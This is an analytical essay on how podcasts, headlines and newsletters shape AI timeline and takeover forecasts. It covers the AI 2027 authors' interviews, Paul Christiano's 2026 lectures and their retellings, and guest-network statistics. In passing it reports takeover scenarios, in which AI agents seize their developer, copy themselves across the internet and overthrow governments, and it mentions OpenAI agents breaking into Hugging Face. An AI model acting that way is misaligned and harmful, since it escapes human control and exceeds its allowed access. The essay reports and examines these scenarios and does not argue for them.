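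Others thought TBPN had little independence to lose. Defector, a sports and culture site, called it a "propaganda operation" in a headline. PPC Land, which covers the advertising industry, argued more mildly that nobody had really tested TBPN's independence before the sale, because the show already agreed with the industry it covered. PPC Land's argument is more convincing than Kantrowitz's complaint, at least for regular viewers, who knew that TBPN was friendly to technology companies and presumably liked that. The sale created a new, narrower problem by giving the hosts a reason to favour one company over its rivals.

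Axios wondered whether those rivals would still send their executives. In November 2026 TBPN was still broadcasting every weekday and reporting to Lehane, according to Everything-PR's *TBPN Explained* (2026). The guide also advises publicists on how to get clients onto the show, so TBPN evidently still takes guests from outside OpenAI. Counting guests from Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the six months before and after the purchase would show whether rivals appear as often as they did. If their number fell sharply while OpenAI's held steady, viewers would now be hearing OpenAI's expectations about AI far more often than its competitors'.

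### Does access soften the questions?

A journalist at a large news organisation told Edelman that podcasters "don't ask tough questions" and that their shows are "a safe space for prominent people". Hosts do have an incentive to go easy on guests, because an executive can choose among dozens of shows, and a host who embarrasses one executive may lose the next. But the journalist, whom Edelman didn't name, also admitted to competing with podcasters for the same audience.

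The pressure is sometimes visible. In October 2026, Mark Guiducci of *Vanity Fair* was interviewing Altman for a podcast and began to ask about a woman who died by suicide after talking to ChatGPT. A publicist interrupted from behind the camera, said there were two minutes left and asked whether they could talk about the future of AI instead (James, 2026, *OpenAI Publicist Interrupts Sam Altman Question On Suicide*). Altman looked puzzled, said he could stay a little longer and answered. He said these were some of the hardest questions OpenAI faced, that even experts weren't sure what to do, and that the company shouldn't give researchers people's private chats without consent.

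The publicist chose a safer subject. A question about 2035 is easier for an AI company than one about a death that has already happened, because nobody can yet show that the answer is wrong. Companies that steer interviews this way will produce more forecasts on air, whatever the host wanted to discuss. Most interviews don't show the negotiations beforehand, so we can't tell from this one case how common the practice is.

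Defenders of expert hosts usually say that they ask harder questions than a general reporter could. Patel's interview with Noam Brown supports this. It includes a section of about 21 minutes on alignment and the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and another on how anyone will know when alignment is solved. Patel began with OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, which had taken 10,000 agents 88 hours. He calculated that their output equalled about 4,000 years of one person's full-time thinking, and asked why so many agents didn't get in one another's way. Brown conceded that "we don't have very good science" on agents working together at that scale. A reporter who didn't know the field probably wouldn't have got that answer.

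But Patel also said that he hadn't seen how the system worked, because OpenAI hadn't released the model. He could question Brown's reasoning but had to rely on him for the facts. Even a very well-prepared host faces this limit, especially with the newest systems, which forecasters most want to know about.

His September panel shows another limit. Patel opened by asking why the world might not have billions of superintelligent systems by 2036, leaving aside wars and bans, so he treated superintelligence within ten years as the normal expectation. A host who spent less time with AI researchers might have asked for evidence that it was coming at all. The panellists still gave some good reasons for doubt. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra said that models might master every benchmark and still fail at messier real work, though he thought this unlikely. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI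 who now works at Thinking Machines, described a cycle in which people greet each new model as AGI and find it dumb about a month later.

Technical knowledge doesn't necessarily make a host ask tougher questions. An expert may catch a mistake about computing power but not ask a friend why last year's forecast was wrong. Guiducci didn't need training in machine learning to ask Altman an uncomfortable question, and hosts don't need it to ask a forecaster for a probability, a date and a list of earlier predictions.

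## The same guests on many shows

If several hosts choose the same forecaster, anyone who follows more than one of their shows will hear the same opinion more than once. A guest circuit is a set of shows that share guests, and researchers can map one from public data. *Mapping the Podcast Ecosystem with the Structured Podcast Research Corpus* (Litterer, Jurgens and Card, 2024) does this for most English-language podcasts with public feeds, but its data cover only May and June 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

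### Mapping a circuit

Podcasts don't publish their guest lists in any standard form, so Litterer and colleagues extracted the names from text. They used software to transcribe 1.1 million episodes and collected every full name in the episode description or the first 350 words of the transcript. Many of those names belonged to people the speakers only mentioned, so paid annotators labelled 2,000 names as host, guest or neither, and the researchers trained a language model on the labels. The model classified 88% of new examples correctly. It mistakenly listed the actor Ryan Reynolds as a host because he appears in a common podcast advertisement.

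The researchers then linked two podcasts whenever they had a guest in common. They left out the more common half of names, since two different people named John Smith would have created a false link. The resulting network has 10,480 podcasts and 26,589 links, so each podcast is linked to about five others on average.

A few frequent guests can create a lot of links between shows. Someone who appears on k shows links k(k − 1)/2 pairs of shows. The writer Matt Ridley was a guest on 21 episodes in those two months, and if each was on a different show, he could have produced 210 links by himself.

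Litterer and colleagues measured clustering with modularity, which compares the number of shared-guest links between shows in the same category with the number expected by chance. A score of zero means the two are equal. Sports scored 0.155 and business 0.134, so both categories are fairly closed. News scored 0.064, religion 0.045, society 0.013 and education 0.011.

The study gives no score for technology. Its only specific finding about technology shows is that the voices are among the lowest-pitched of any category, perhaps because few of the speakers are women. The study therefore can't show that AI podcasts share a closed circle of guests, but it provides a method for finding out.

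Even a score for AI shows would need careful interpretation, because small categories can't score high. The maximum is 2a(1 − a), where a is the category's share of all the link ends in the network. A category with half of them could score 0.5, but one with 2% could score at most about 0.039. AI shows could therefore look more open than sports shows even if they never shared a guest with shows in other categories.

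Bloomberg reporters tried something similar for politics, on a much smaller scale. In Noise Over Noise's *The New Mainstream Media*, Davey Alba and Leon Yin describe how their team listed the guests in 2,002 videos released over two years by nine large YouTube shows with mostly male audiences. Donald Trump had been on all nine shows. Alba called the shows "very tightly networked" and said they had "quite a unified message".

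But the team only considered shows that had hosted Trump, so he was bound to appear on all nine. His appearances alone link all 36 possible pairs of shows. A better test would remove him and count the remaining links. One of the nine hosts was Lex Fridman, whose usual guests are technologists and scientists, so the political circuit overlaps with the AI circuit on at least one show.

### The authors of *AI 2027*

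The authors of *AI 2027* took a single piece of work to many shows, which makes it easy to see what they repeated. This is a partial list of their appearances:

- **3 April 2025:** Daniel Kokotajlo and the blogger Scott Alexander launch the scenario with Patel, in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*. It is Alexander's first podcast.
- **11 April:** Kokotajlo makes a return visit to a technology podcast, in Hard Fork's *Big Tech's Tariff Chaos + A.I. 2027 + Llama Drama* (2025).
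- **15 April:** Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), in *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report*, discuss it on the Lawfare podcast. Lifland is a co-author.
- **15 May:** Kokotajlo talks to Douthat.
- **12 June:** Harris (2025), in *Countdown to Superintelligence*, interviews Kokotajlo.
- **17 July:** Kokotajlo is the guest in the Center for Humane Technology's *Daniel Kokotajlo Forecasts the End of Human Dominance* (2025).
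- **21 October:** Rodriguez (2025), in *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, interviews him for 80,000 Hours.
- **27–28 July 2026 (recording dates):** Kokotajlo gives 80,000 Hours a second interview, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise.
- **3 August:** Lifland answers detailed questions about the scenario in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026).
- **7 August:** Kokotajlo returns to Lawfare, which puts out the same recording on a second feed four days later.

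That makes ten interviews on eight shows, and Kokotajlo appears in nine of the interviews. The 2020 method gives these shows 22 of the 28 possible links, and Kokotajlo accounts for 21 of them. But the list has the same flaw as Bloomberg's, because it includes only shows that booked an author.

Hosts introduced Kokotajlo in much the same way each time. On Patel's show, on 80,000 Hours and at the Center for Humane Technology, listeners heard that he had risked millions of dollars to speak freely after leaving OpenAI. (The Center dated his departure to 2023, the other two to 2024.) Another regular credential was "What 2026 Looks Like", his 2021 blog post about the next five years of AI. Alexander told Patel's listeners that it was "almost exactly right", and Kokotajlo replied that Alexander was overselling it a little. The biography on Harris's episode page lists the post's successful predictions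 and no failures. Someone who heard all of these introductions would have heard about the same good forecast several times.

Kokotajlo also repeated some arguments from show to show. He told both Patel and Rodriguez that experts keep saying the current kind of AI will never do a particular thing, and that it then does it a year or two later. A version of this argument appears in the summary of his 2026 interview. He told both Douthat and Rodriguez that American car factories had switched to making bombers in the Second World War, and that superintelligent AI could more quickly convert factories to making robots.

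Kokotajlo's dates changed much more than his arguments. By May 2025 he had moved his guess from 2027 to 2028, and in September he told 80,000 Hours "like 2029 or something". Lifland later gave Kokotajlo's median for AI that beats top experts as 2030, the figure Ord reproduced. In late July 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. That is an earlier milestone than the one Lifland described, so the two medians don't conflict.

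The order of release can make these changes hard to follow. The AXRP episode came out on 3 August 2026, but Lifland was apparently speaking months earlier, since he mentioned Claude Opus 4.6 as a recent model and warned that his figures might already be too late. Four days later, Lawfare's listeners heard Kokotajlo call 2030 "a bit of a long timeline" for superintelligence, when AXRP's listeners had just heard 2030 given for an easier milestone. Anyone who heard both episodes could easily have thought that he had changed his mind that week. The 80,000 Hours interview of October 2025 was also released about six weeks after Rodriguez recorded it on 9 September.

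*AI 2040: Plan A*, the authors' 2026 work, describes how the United States and China might agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it is "not a prediction, it's a recommendation", and the authors put the chance of anything like it happening at 5–20%. The title could add to the confusion, because someone who saw only it and *AI 2027* might think the authors had pushed their forecast back by thirteen years.

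Relying heavily on one spokesman also hid a disagreement. Lifland told AXRP that his median forecast for AI better than top experts was about 2035, five years later than Kokotajlo's. Lifland had written the scenario's first draft, and the forecasting page originally displayed his numbers, but journalists credited them to Kokotajlo, contrary to the label beside the graphs. Lifland attributed this to Kokotajlo being more prominent. The team sensibly responded by displaying Kokotajlo's numbers as well, but this gives the better-known author's opinion even more exposure.

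### Newsletters that feed the podcasts

Newsletter writers add to the repetition by writing about podcasts and then going on them. Alexander introduced *AI 2027* in his own newsletter, and on 14 April 2025 the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) released the post as audio. The post's subtitle was "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", so listeners got a correction that the scenario's title lacked.

Zvi Mowshowitz, whose newsletter quoted Douthat's interview with Vance at length, is an even clearer example. *Is o3 AGI?* was his ninth appearance on Cognitive Revolution, a record at the time. The host, Nathan Labenz, introduced it as an audio version of Mowshowitz's latest 10,000-word post, for people who would rather listen. Mowshowitz told listeners that "the posts are canon" and that he was now speaking off the cuff. Someone who read the post and heard the episode got the same person's opinion twice,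 stated less carefully in the episode.

The same questions also recur across shows. Patel had asked Dario Amodei why AI models that have absorbed the whole internet don't connect facts into new discoveries. Alexander responded to the question, Patel raised it again with him and Kokotajlo on launch day, and Labenz then put it to Mowshowitz. Labenz did more than repeat the question, because he brought new evidence. Google's "co-scientist" system had ranked one explanation of a puzzle about bacteria above all others, and researchers had already confirmed that explanation in experiments they hadn't yet published. Still, the question had now taken up time in three episodes across two shows.

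Some episodes reuse existing material. The first 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo begins with about 35 minutes of audio from the organisation's video about *AI 2027*, and Rodriguez advised people who already knew the story to skip it.

### How repetition misleads

Repeat bookings can change the average forecast that listeners hear. In the earlier invented example, hosts invited six people who expected advanced AI in 2028 and eight who expected it in 2040, and the guests' average forecast was 2034.9. If each of the six appeared on five shows and each of the eight on only one, there would be 30 episodes with a guest who says 2028 and eight with a guest who says 2040. The average forecast across episodes would then be 2030.5. Almost four in five episodes would feature someone who expects 2028, compared with one in five people in the pool from which hosts chose their guests.

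Only uneven repetition has this effect. If all 14 guests did five shows each, the average would stay at 2034.9. If the guests with later forecasts got the extra bookings, it would rise to 2038.4. The argument therefore depends on evidence that guests who forecast early dates get more repeat bookings than those who forecast late ones, and Kokotajlo's many interviews are only one case.

Even repetition can mislead in a different way, by making listeners too sure. This formula gives the number of independent opinions that would be worth as much as n related ones:

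effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the forecasters' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they all make the same mistake. If each forecast has an error variance of σ², the average of n forecasts has a variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, while the average of k independent ones has a variance of σ²/k. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives the formula for the effective number.

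Twenty episodes with a correlation of 0.5 carry about as much information as 1.9 independent opinions. More episodes hardly help:

| Correlation between errors | 5 episodes | 20 episodes | 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 100.0 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Suppose a single forecaster is typically wrong by ten years. The average of 20 independent forecasts would typically be wrong by 2.2 years, but if the forecasters' errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would typically be wrong by 7.2 years. A listener who treats related forecasts as independent will think the date is known much more precisely than it is.

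Nobody knows the correlation for AI forecasters, and the formula wrongly assumes it is the same for every pair. It must be close to 1 for two interviews with Kokotajlo in the same month. It is lower for Kokotajlo and Lifland, who disagree by five years, but both rely on the trend in the evaluator METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. If that trend is a poor guide, both will be wrong in the same direction. Guests from different companies who have never met can also share an error, so a varied guest list may include fewer independent opinions than it appears to.

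Listeners also have to hear the repeats, or hear about them, for repetition to mislead them. Vance read *AI 2027* but skipped Douthat's interview about it, and someone who follows only one of these shows may hear the forecast just once. It is not known how many investors, engineers or officials follow several of them.

### In defence of repeat guests

A guest who appears on another show may face new questions. Patel pressed Kokotajlo and Alexander on why earlier optimists had been wrong about how fast AI would become useful. Douthat asked about zoning and supply chains, and bet that mass production of robot plumbers would take five to ten years after a superintelligence designed them. Kokotajlo called that "a reasonable take", but expected it to go substantially faster. When Rodriguez questioned him, he gave a 30% or 40% chance that the current approach to AI would stall over the next few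 years.

The AXRP interview was the most probing. The host, Daniel Filan, asked why the scenario's superintelligent AI waits about two years before killing everyone, and Lifland admitted that the authors hadn't thought much about the exact timing. He also put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50%. That estimate would have been important information for anyone who knew only the scenario's darker ending, as Kokotajlo had described it to Douthat. But the episode appeared on a specialist show sixteen months after the launch, and probably reached far fewer people.

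In 2026 Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he had a possible regret about *AI 2040*, in which almost nothing important happens until the United States and China make a deal. He now thought the United States should regulate its own companies first, and he had told 80,000 Hours the same thing a week earlier.

I think these interviews justify repeat bookings for anyone who wants to understand Kokotajlo's reasoning. But they don't help a listener who wants to know how many forecasters agree with him, because they only explain one person's forecast in more depth.

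Hosts can also say that they have few experts to choose from. Three people worked full-time on *AI 2027*, and Lifland said they wrote it because nobody else had produced a complete, realistic scenario. He was disappointed that so few good alternatives followed. In April 2025, a host who wanted a month-by-month account of an AI takeover therefore had very few people to invite.

That excuse is weaker for a host who just wants a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive, since many researchers have answered surveys on the question. It doesn't fully hold even for *AI 2027*. Lifland credited Peter Johnson and the pseudonymous critic titotal with finding problems in the team's timelines model, and the team changed the model partly in response. Either of them would have given listeners a more independent opinion than another interview with an author.

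### How to count AI guests

The 2020 network is too old to settle the matter for AI, and it leaves out programmes that appear only on YouTube. Its two-month span is also too short, because a forecaster who does eight shows in sixteen months might appear on only one or two in that time.

A count for AI could be small. Ten shows with 50 episodes a year would produce 500 episodes, few enough for a researcher to check every guest by hand instead of relying on a model that is 88% accurate. The researcher should choose the shows by a fixed rule, such as the share of episodes about AI, before looking at their guests. Otherwise the study would repeat Bloomberg's problem with Trump. The researcher should also count episodes duplicated in Lawfare's feeds only once, and count newsletter posts read aloud separately.

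For each guest, a researcher would need the number of appearances, the recording dates, and the guest's published probabilities for one agreed milestone. The probabilities would be the hardest to get, since many guests have never published any and the rest define advanced AI in different ways. A short questionnaire to all the guests might fill the gaps. If guests with five bookings expected advanced AI no sooner than guests with one, repeat bookings would not explain why forecasts on air favour early dates.

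## What an interview, a title and a newsletter do to a forecast

A forecast can change on its way from the forecaster to the audience, even if the host chose the guest well. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described the risk of an AI takeover in three public lectures and then on the Dwarkesh Podcast. By 20 November at least ten news articles and newsletter posts had retold some of what he said. His forecast is a good one to follow because he gave probabilities and anyone can watch the recordings.

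Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers. He led alignment research at OpenAI and later AI safety at a US government institute, and he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. That month he estimated a 4% chance that people would catastrophically lose control of AI within a year and a 15% chance that they would within three years. He said these estimates were subjective judgements.

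### The lectures and the headlines

Christiano spoke in Toronto on three consecutive evenings, from 9 to 11 November, in a series hosted by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* lists each evening at 90 minutes, which gave him time for detail. *Driverless*, a newsletter post by the Canadian journalist Wells (2026), quotes the opening lecture at length. Christiano began with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems would be in charge, and that a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military.

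He then said that if AI development continued as fast as possible, a takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip". He hoped governments would slow development and make a takeover less likely, though he thought the risk would remain exceptionally high even then. He saw meaningful risk in the next six to 12 months, but said much of it was further out.

Christiano also told the audience that, for most people in the room, an AI accident was the most likely cause of death. In Wells's subtitle this became "AI will probably kill most of us", a much stronger claim. Suppose someone has a 30% chance of dying from AI, 20% from heart disease, 17% from cancer and smaller chances of everything else (invented figures). AI is then the most likely cause of death, but the person will probably die of something else. The post itself keeps nearly all of Christiano's conditions, so the only serious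 distortion is in the subtitle, which readers see first.

News reports kept less of the forecast. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026), in *Newsweek*, quoted the sentence accurately, but its headline dropped "I think" and "in this room", and the article gave no probabilities. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), in Forbes Australia, reported the three-year and six-to-12-month warnings without the coin flip or the condition attached to it. A second *Newsweek* article, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), covered the later lectures, in which Christiano explained how an AI system might recruit human allies and leave the public unsure whom to blame. Those lectures supplied much of the reasoning behind the forecast but seem to have produced fewer headlines.

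Gizmodo's *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely ...* (Dellinger, 2026) was probably the best of the early news reports. It included the coin flip, the condition, Christiano's September figures and his remark that companies like OpenAI won't in fact build as fast as they can. It also quoted a post by Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research. Shlegeris gave "maybe 20%" odds that within a year AI would stop people from living normally, because they would be "dead or enslaved" or would have suffered from the resulting chaos.

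Four days later, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026), a Futurism article that cited Gizmodo, wrongly attributed Shlegeris's sentence to Christiano. Wilkins also changed the timeframe of the coin flip from three years to "the next year or so". The next day, *Член ради директорів OpenAI каже, що вже за рік ми можемо опинитися ...* (2026), on the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал, repeated the false attribution. Wilkins had linked to the video of the lecture, so a reader willing to watch for an hour and a half could have found the mistake.

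### The interview, its title and its summary

*Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) is a 99-minute interview released on 16 November. Early on, Christiano said there was a severe risk even over the next six to 12 months. Patel asked whether he meant a takeover, and then how likely that was. Christiano answered that it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year", and significantly more than 10% if developers took no precautions that would slow them down. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about 1 in 3 "if we do not slow".

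The first of these answers is less precise than it sounds. Christiano was only choosing whether 1% or 10% was nearer to his estimate. If nearness is measured by ratio, the midpoint is about 3%, so his September figure of 4% would also have counted as nearer to 10%. He had probably raised his estimate since then, because he told Patel about new evidence, including hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. But a listener can't tell from this answer whether he would have said 6% or 15%.

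Patel titled the episode "We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government". "Could" is true of anything that isn't impossible, so the title gives no idea of the odds. But it only describes what AI systems would be able to do, and doesn't predict that they will do it. The title is a fair account of Christiano's concern, because he had told Patel it was urgent to find out whether such systems were three, six or 12 months away. The line below it, "It would be hard for humanity to recover", is worse, because readers can't tell what humanity would be recovering from.

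The written summary comes next and is more carefully worded. It gives the 1 in 3 chance, along with its assumption of no slowing down and Christiano's view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. But it leaves out the 10%, so a reader could mistake the 1 in 3 for the risk of a takeover and overstate Christiano's estimate roughly threefold.

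The show promoted Christiano differently when he first appeared. The notes to that episode, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano*, advertised his "relatively modest timelines" of 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. The episode ran for more than three hours under the title "Preventing an AI takeover", which contains no date. The 2026 title was alarming at least partly because the forecast had become more alarming.

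The Next Web then reported the interview better than most news sites had reported the lectures. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) gave all three of Christiano's answers with their conditions, although the headline turned his comparison into an estimate. It also reported his admission that few people share his view that the labs should pause work on better training algorithms until their security improves. That detail helps readers judge whether a forecaster is bold. Patel's summary leaves it out and presents only the argument for the pause.

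### Two newsletter recaps

The day after the episode's release, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström wrote about it in a post titled *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026). He retold Christiano's scenario, in which a swarm of AI agents takes over the company that built it, copies itself across the internet and then overthrows the government. He noted that Christiano was "careful to stress that timelines are highly uncertain", but the post's title does not mention that uncertainty.

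Zvi Mowshowitz's recap, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), appeared three days later. Near the top, he writes that there is "a 50% chance things end disastrously" if people press ahead as fast as they can. This is the same 50% estimate as in the first lecture, but without the three-year limit and with a vaguer disaster in place of "takeover". He also puts the risk of losing control within the year at more than 10% without a significant slowdown, which he says seems unlikely. In the passage he quotes, Christiano says only that people will probably need to slow the process in some way.

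These changes are fairly small, and readers can spot them because Mowshowitz copies long stretches of the transcript underneath. He reproduces Patel's summary, including its condition, and links to the podcast and all three lectures. He also warns that he has dropped some points and paraphrased others, and suggests reading or listening to the whole thing.

Here is the forecast in its main versions:

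| Version | Event | By when | Chance | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September statement | Catastrophic loss of control | 1 year / 3 years | 4% / 15% | None |
| First lecture | AI takeover | 3 years | About 50% | Development as fast as possible |
| Interview | AI takeover | 1 year | Closer to 10% than 1% | None |
| Interview | AI takeover | 1 year | Significantly more than 10% | Full speed, no real precautions |
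| Interview | Superintelligence | 1 year | About 1 in 3 | No slowing |
| Episode title | AI able to overthrow the government | 12 months | "Could" | None |
| Episode summary | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 year | 1 in 3 | No slowing |
| Mowshowitz's opening | "Things end disastrously" | Not given | 50% | Development as fast as possible |

Christiano's own statements differ from one another almost as much as the retellings differ from what he said. Much of the gap between the 15% he gave in September and the 50% he gave in the lecture comes from the condition attached to the lecture figure, so someone who remembers only the two numbers might think his estimate had more than tripled in two months. The longer written versions mostly kept the probabilities. Time limits and conditions were lost more easily, and a probability is hard to use without them.

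### Questions that ask for a date or a story

A long interview gives a guest time to reject a badly framed question. When Patel interviewed Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, he suggested that Greenblatt expected AI to be better than people at any job "by 2030 or something". Greenblatt replied that he expected AI to fully automate AI research around 2030 or 2031, and that his median for AI that beats all humans on the job was about 2033. But he said the second milestone would probably follow within a year of AI research being fully automated.

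Greenblatt explained that these seemingly inconsistent figures are compatible because the difference between two medians can be larger than the median difference. For example, suppose there are five equally likely futures in which AI automates AI research in 2028, 2029, 2030, 2034 or 2040, and the second milestone follows 1, 1, 3, 1 or 5 years later, respectively. The second milestone then arrives in 2029, 2030, 2033, 2035 or 2045. The median dates are 2030 and 2033, three years apart, but the median wait is one year.

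Few news reports would have room for that point, and it got little time even in the interview. Greenblatt stated it in one sentence and then said "Anyway, whatever", and Patel moved on. Most listeners probably remembered a date or two without knowing how they fitted together.

Greenblatt was more insistent in a podcast that Redwood Research produced itself. Shlegeris asked him for his "P(doom)", the field's slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Greenblatt replied that it depended on the definition, and started with the probability of a takeover by misaligned AI. The question calls for a single memorable number, but a patient host lets the guest explain which of several numbers he is giving.

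Hosts can also make a forecast less vague. Christiano had spoken of a "pretty severe risk" before Patel asked him where he would place it, and listeners learned much more because of that question. Patel also asked for a story. The chapter on how a takeover could happen lasts nearly 15 minutes, and the episode summary advertises "a concrete scenario". Such a scenario helps people understand the mechanism and gives skeptics particular steps to attack, though listeners may well remember the story and forget the odds.

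### Where people stop watching

Many viewers never reach the later parts of an interview. One video maker quoted earlier found that viewers watched, on average, 12% of a podcast on one channel, and Manifund's ranking assumed 33%. For Christiano's 99-minute interview, that would be about 12 or 33 minutes. He gives his numbers and their conditions within the first 12 minutes. The chapter on security at the AI labs starts after 35 minutes, and the case for pausing now after 53. A viewer who left at either point would have heard his alarming numbers but not the main discussion of what to do about them. Constantin's readers, by contrast, learned of the proposed pause in the first paragraph.

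Short clips leave out even more. If Patel is right that YouTube Shorts produced at least half of his show's growth, much of his audience probably saw a clip before they heard a full episode. He also advises writing tweets as if to a group chat of friends.

A clip can keep the conditions attached to a forecast. Christiano gave Patel his numbers in three sentences totalling 77 words, which take about half a minute to say and would fit in a YouTube Short. But an editor who wants a more striking clip could stop after the first sentence, or start after Christiano has stated his assumptions. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often clips from AI interviews keep the guest's conditions, though a researcher could produce one by comparing a few hundred clips with their transcripts.

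Clips may also get a different reception. Branwen recalls that everyone who mentioned seeing the 2024 interview with Patel was positive about it. When people reposted clips from it on Twitter in mid-2026, most comments were extremely negative. Clips reach people who didn't choose the show, which could explain the difference. But this is weak evidence about clips, because the public mood about AI could also have changed in two years, and viewers may have come to dislike the computer-generated avatar that stood in for Branwen.

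### A debate that turned into a discussion

With a single guest, the host has to supply all the disagreement. A second forecaster can supply some of it, and Patel tried this 11 days after the Christiano episode. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil, who had by then moved from Mechanize to Google DeepMind.

They disagreed mainly about a software-only feedback loop, in which the supply of computing power and real-world data stays roughly fixed but AI systems find more efficient ways to use it. That produces better systems, which find further improvements, perhaps fast enough to fit ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thought the evidence was too weak to expect this. Kokotajlo thought AI would probably be doing all AI research by itself in 2027, though perhaps not until 2028 or 2029, and that progress would then most likely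 accelerate a lot. He expected current weaknesses, such as the huge amount of data that models need to learn anything, to disappear relatively quickly after that.

According to Patel's summary, Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. In the transcript, Erdil said 10–20% over the next three years, which run until late November 2029. The summary uses the top of his range and a deadline almost 11 months earlier, and both changes make his forecast sound closer to Kokotajlo's than it was.

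Patel exaggerated in the other direction when he introduced Kokotajlo as believing that AI was likely to kill everyone within the next few years. Kokotajlo replied that he did not think people would "probably all be dead in a couple years". He claimed that people will probably lose control to misaligned AI systems unless AI companies slow down substantially. Yet according to the summary, he "of course, expects superintelligence next year", which is bolder than his opening statement that full automation of AI research was "slightly more likely than not in 2027".

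The two agreed on much more than Patel had expected. Both thought that the gap between their probabilities wasn't huge, that society needs a plan that makes sense in either case, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty will be necessary. They disagreed about how well very powerful AI systems would treat people and about whether it matters that current ones are mostly fairly nice. Erdil also thought it was too early to pause.

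Forecasts of 20% and 50% are close when deciding whether to prepare, because few governments would ignore a one-in-five chance of losing their place in the world. But in odds, 50% is one to one and 20% is one to four, so Kokotajlo must find the evidence at least four times as favourable as Erdil does, or nine times as favourable using Erdil's lower figure of 10%. That difference could easily change the answer to a question such as whether to stop training new models this winter.

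Listeners to the debate could learn how far apart two informed people are on the same question, which they couldn't have learned from either guest's separate interviews. They could also learn that someone with a median of 2040 for full automation can still expect dramatic things soon. For 2027, Erdil predicted AI that can beat any game on the video game store Steam and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. A host who interviewed only Erdil might have promoted the episode with the late date, and listeners might have concluded that he wasn't worried.

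A debate has a bias too, because two people can't represent everyone. Patel opened by saying that he and Christiano had both explained why extreme superintelligence could come soon, and asked Erdil why he thought it unlikely. Erdil, the most sceptical person in the room, therefore had to argue against a position the host shared. The two debaters agreed that a plan was needed, but they might have agreed less with an economist who expects AI to spread as slowly as electricity did.

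### Answering readers' objections

Patel had recently published an essay and a video explaining why he expects superintelligence by 2030. Readers objected, and he answered some of their objections on 24 November in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). Max Farrens, his general manager, read the objections out.

The first came from Jim, a reader who commented on the Substack version. He asked whether Patel had a real job in which he used AI all day, because Jim did and was "not seeing" anything like what Patel described. Patel agreed that current models are worse than people at almost everything, and said he had spent a year and a half arguing that they lack basic learning abilities. His forecast depended on AI research being an exception. Researchers can quickly check whether a new training method works, so AI can practise the task and get good at it. That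 would speed up general progress until AI improved as much in a single year as from GPT-3 to GPT-6.

This is a decent reply, because Jim's experience at work is evidence about today's models, while Patel's claim is about what happens if models become good at one unusual job. But the reply leaves Patel with a forecast that daily experience can hardly contradict before it comes true. He would need to say what someone in AI research should be seeing by, say, the middle of 2027.

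To improve at something, an AI system needs a measure of success defined well enough that the system can't get high scores by cheating. Cindy Wu argued on X that defining this measure, and building the data and practice environments behind it, is most of the work, and that Patel had simply assumed AI would automate that work.

Patel listed measures that he thinks are hard to fake, including how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether a model that has read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity. He also cited a study he had paid for, in which Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. Patel argued that the data had improved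 mainly through filtering and generating text by computer, which AI researchers can do without being experts in anything else.

The study supports Wu at least as much as Patel. Wu had said that most of the gains come from data, and Han found that they do. It is still unclear whether AI can take over producing that data. Public datasets are a limited guide because they may not show what the labs pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write for them. Farrens usefully said on air that he didn't understand where the data would come from.

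Patel spent an episode on objections from named critics and linked to each of their comments, which few newspapers would let a columnist do. The episode was still a weaker test than a debate, because Patel chose the objections, an employee read them out, and neither Jim nor Wu could respond. Erdil was able to respond, and did so three days later.

### What newsletters do better, and worse

A newsletter can show its evidence on the page, so Mowshowitz's readers can compare a paraphrase with the original in a few seconds. Someone listening to a podcast in a car can't do that. Written text is also easier to update. Branwen has added new remarks to the 2024 interview on a personal website, using square brackets so that readers can distinguish them from the original answers.

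Such corrections, when added to the text, may not reach people who have already watched the video. Branwen reports, apparently from Patel's team, that almost nobody both watches a Patel episode and reads its transcript. The published text is also not an exact record of the conversation. Branwen and Patel rearranged some questions and removed padding before releasing theirs, and Redwood used an AI system to edit its transcript for clarity, then spot-checked the result.

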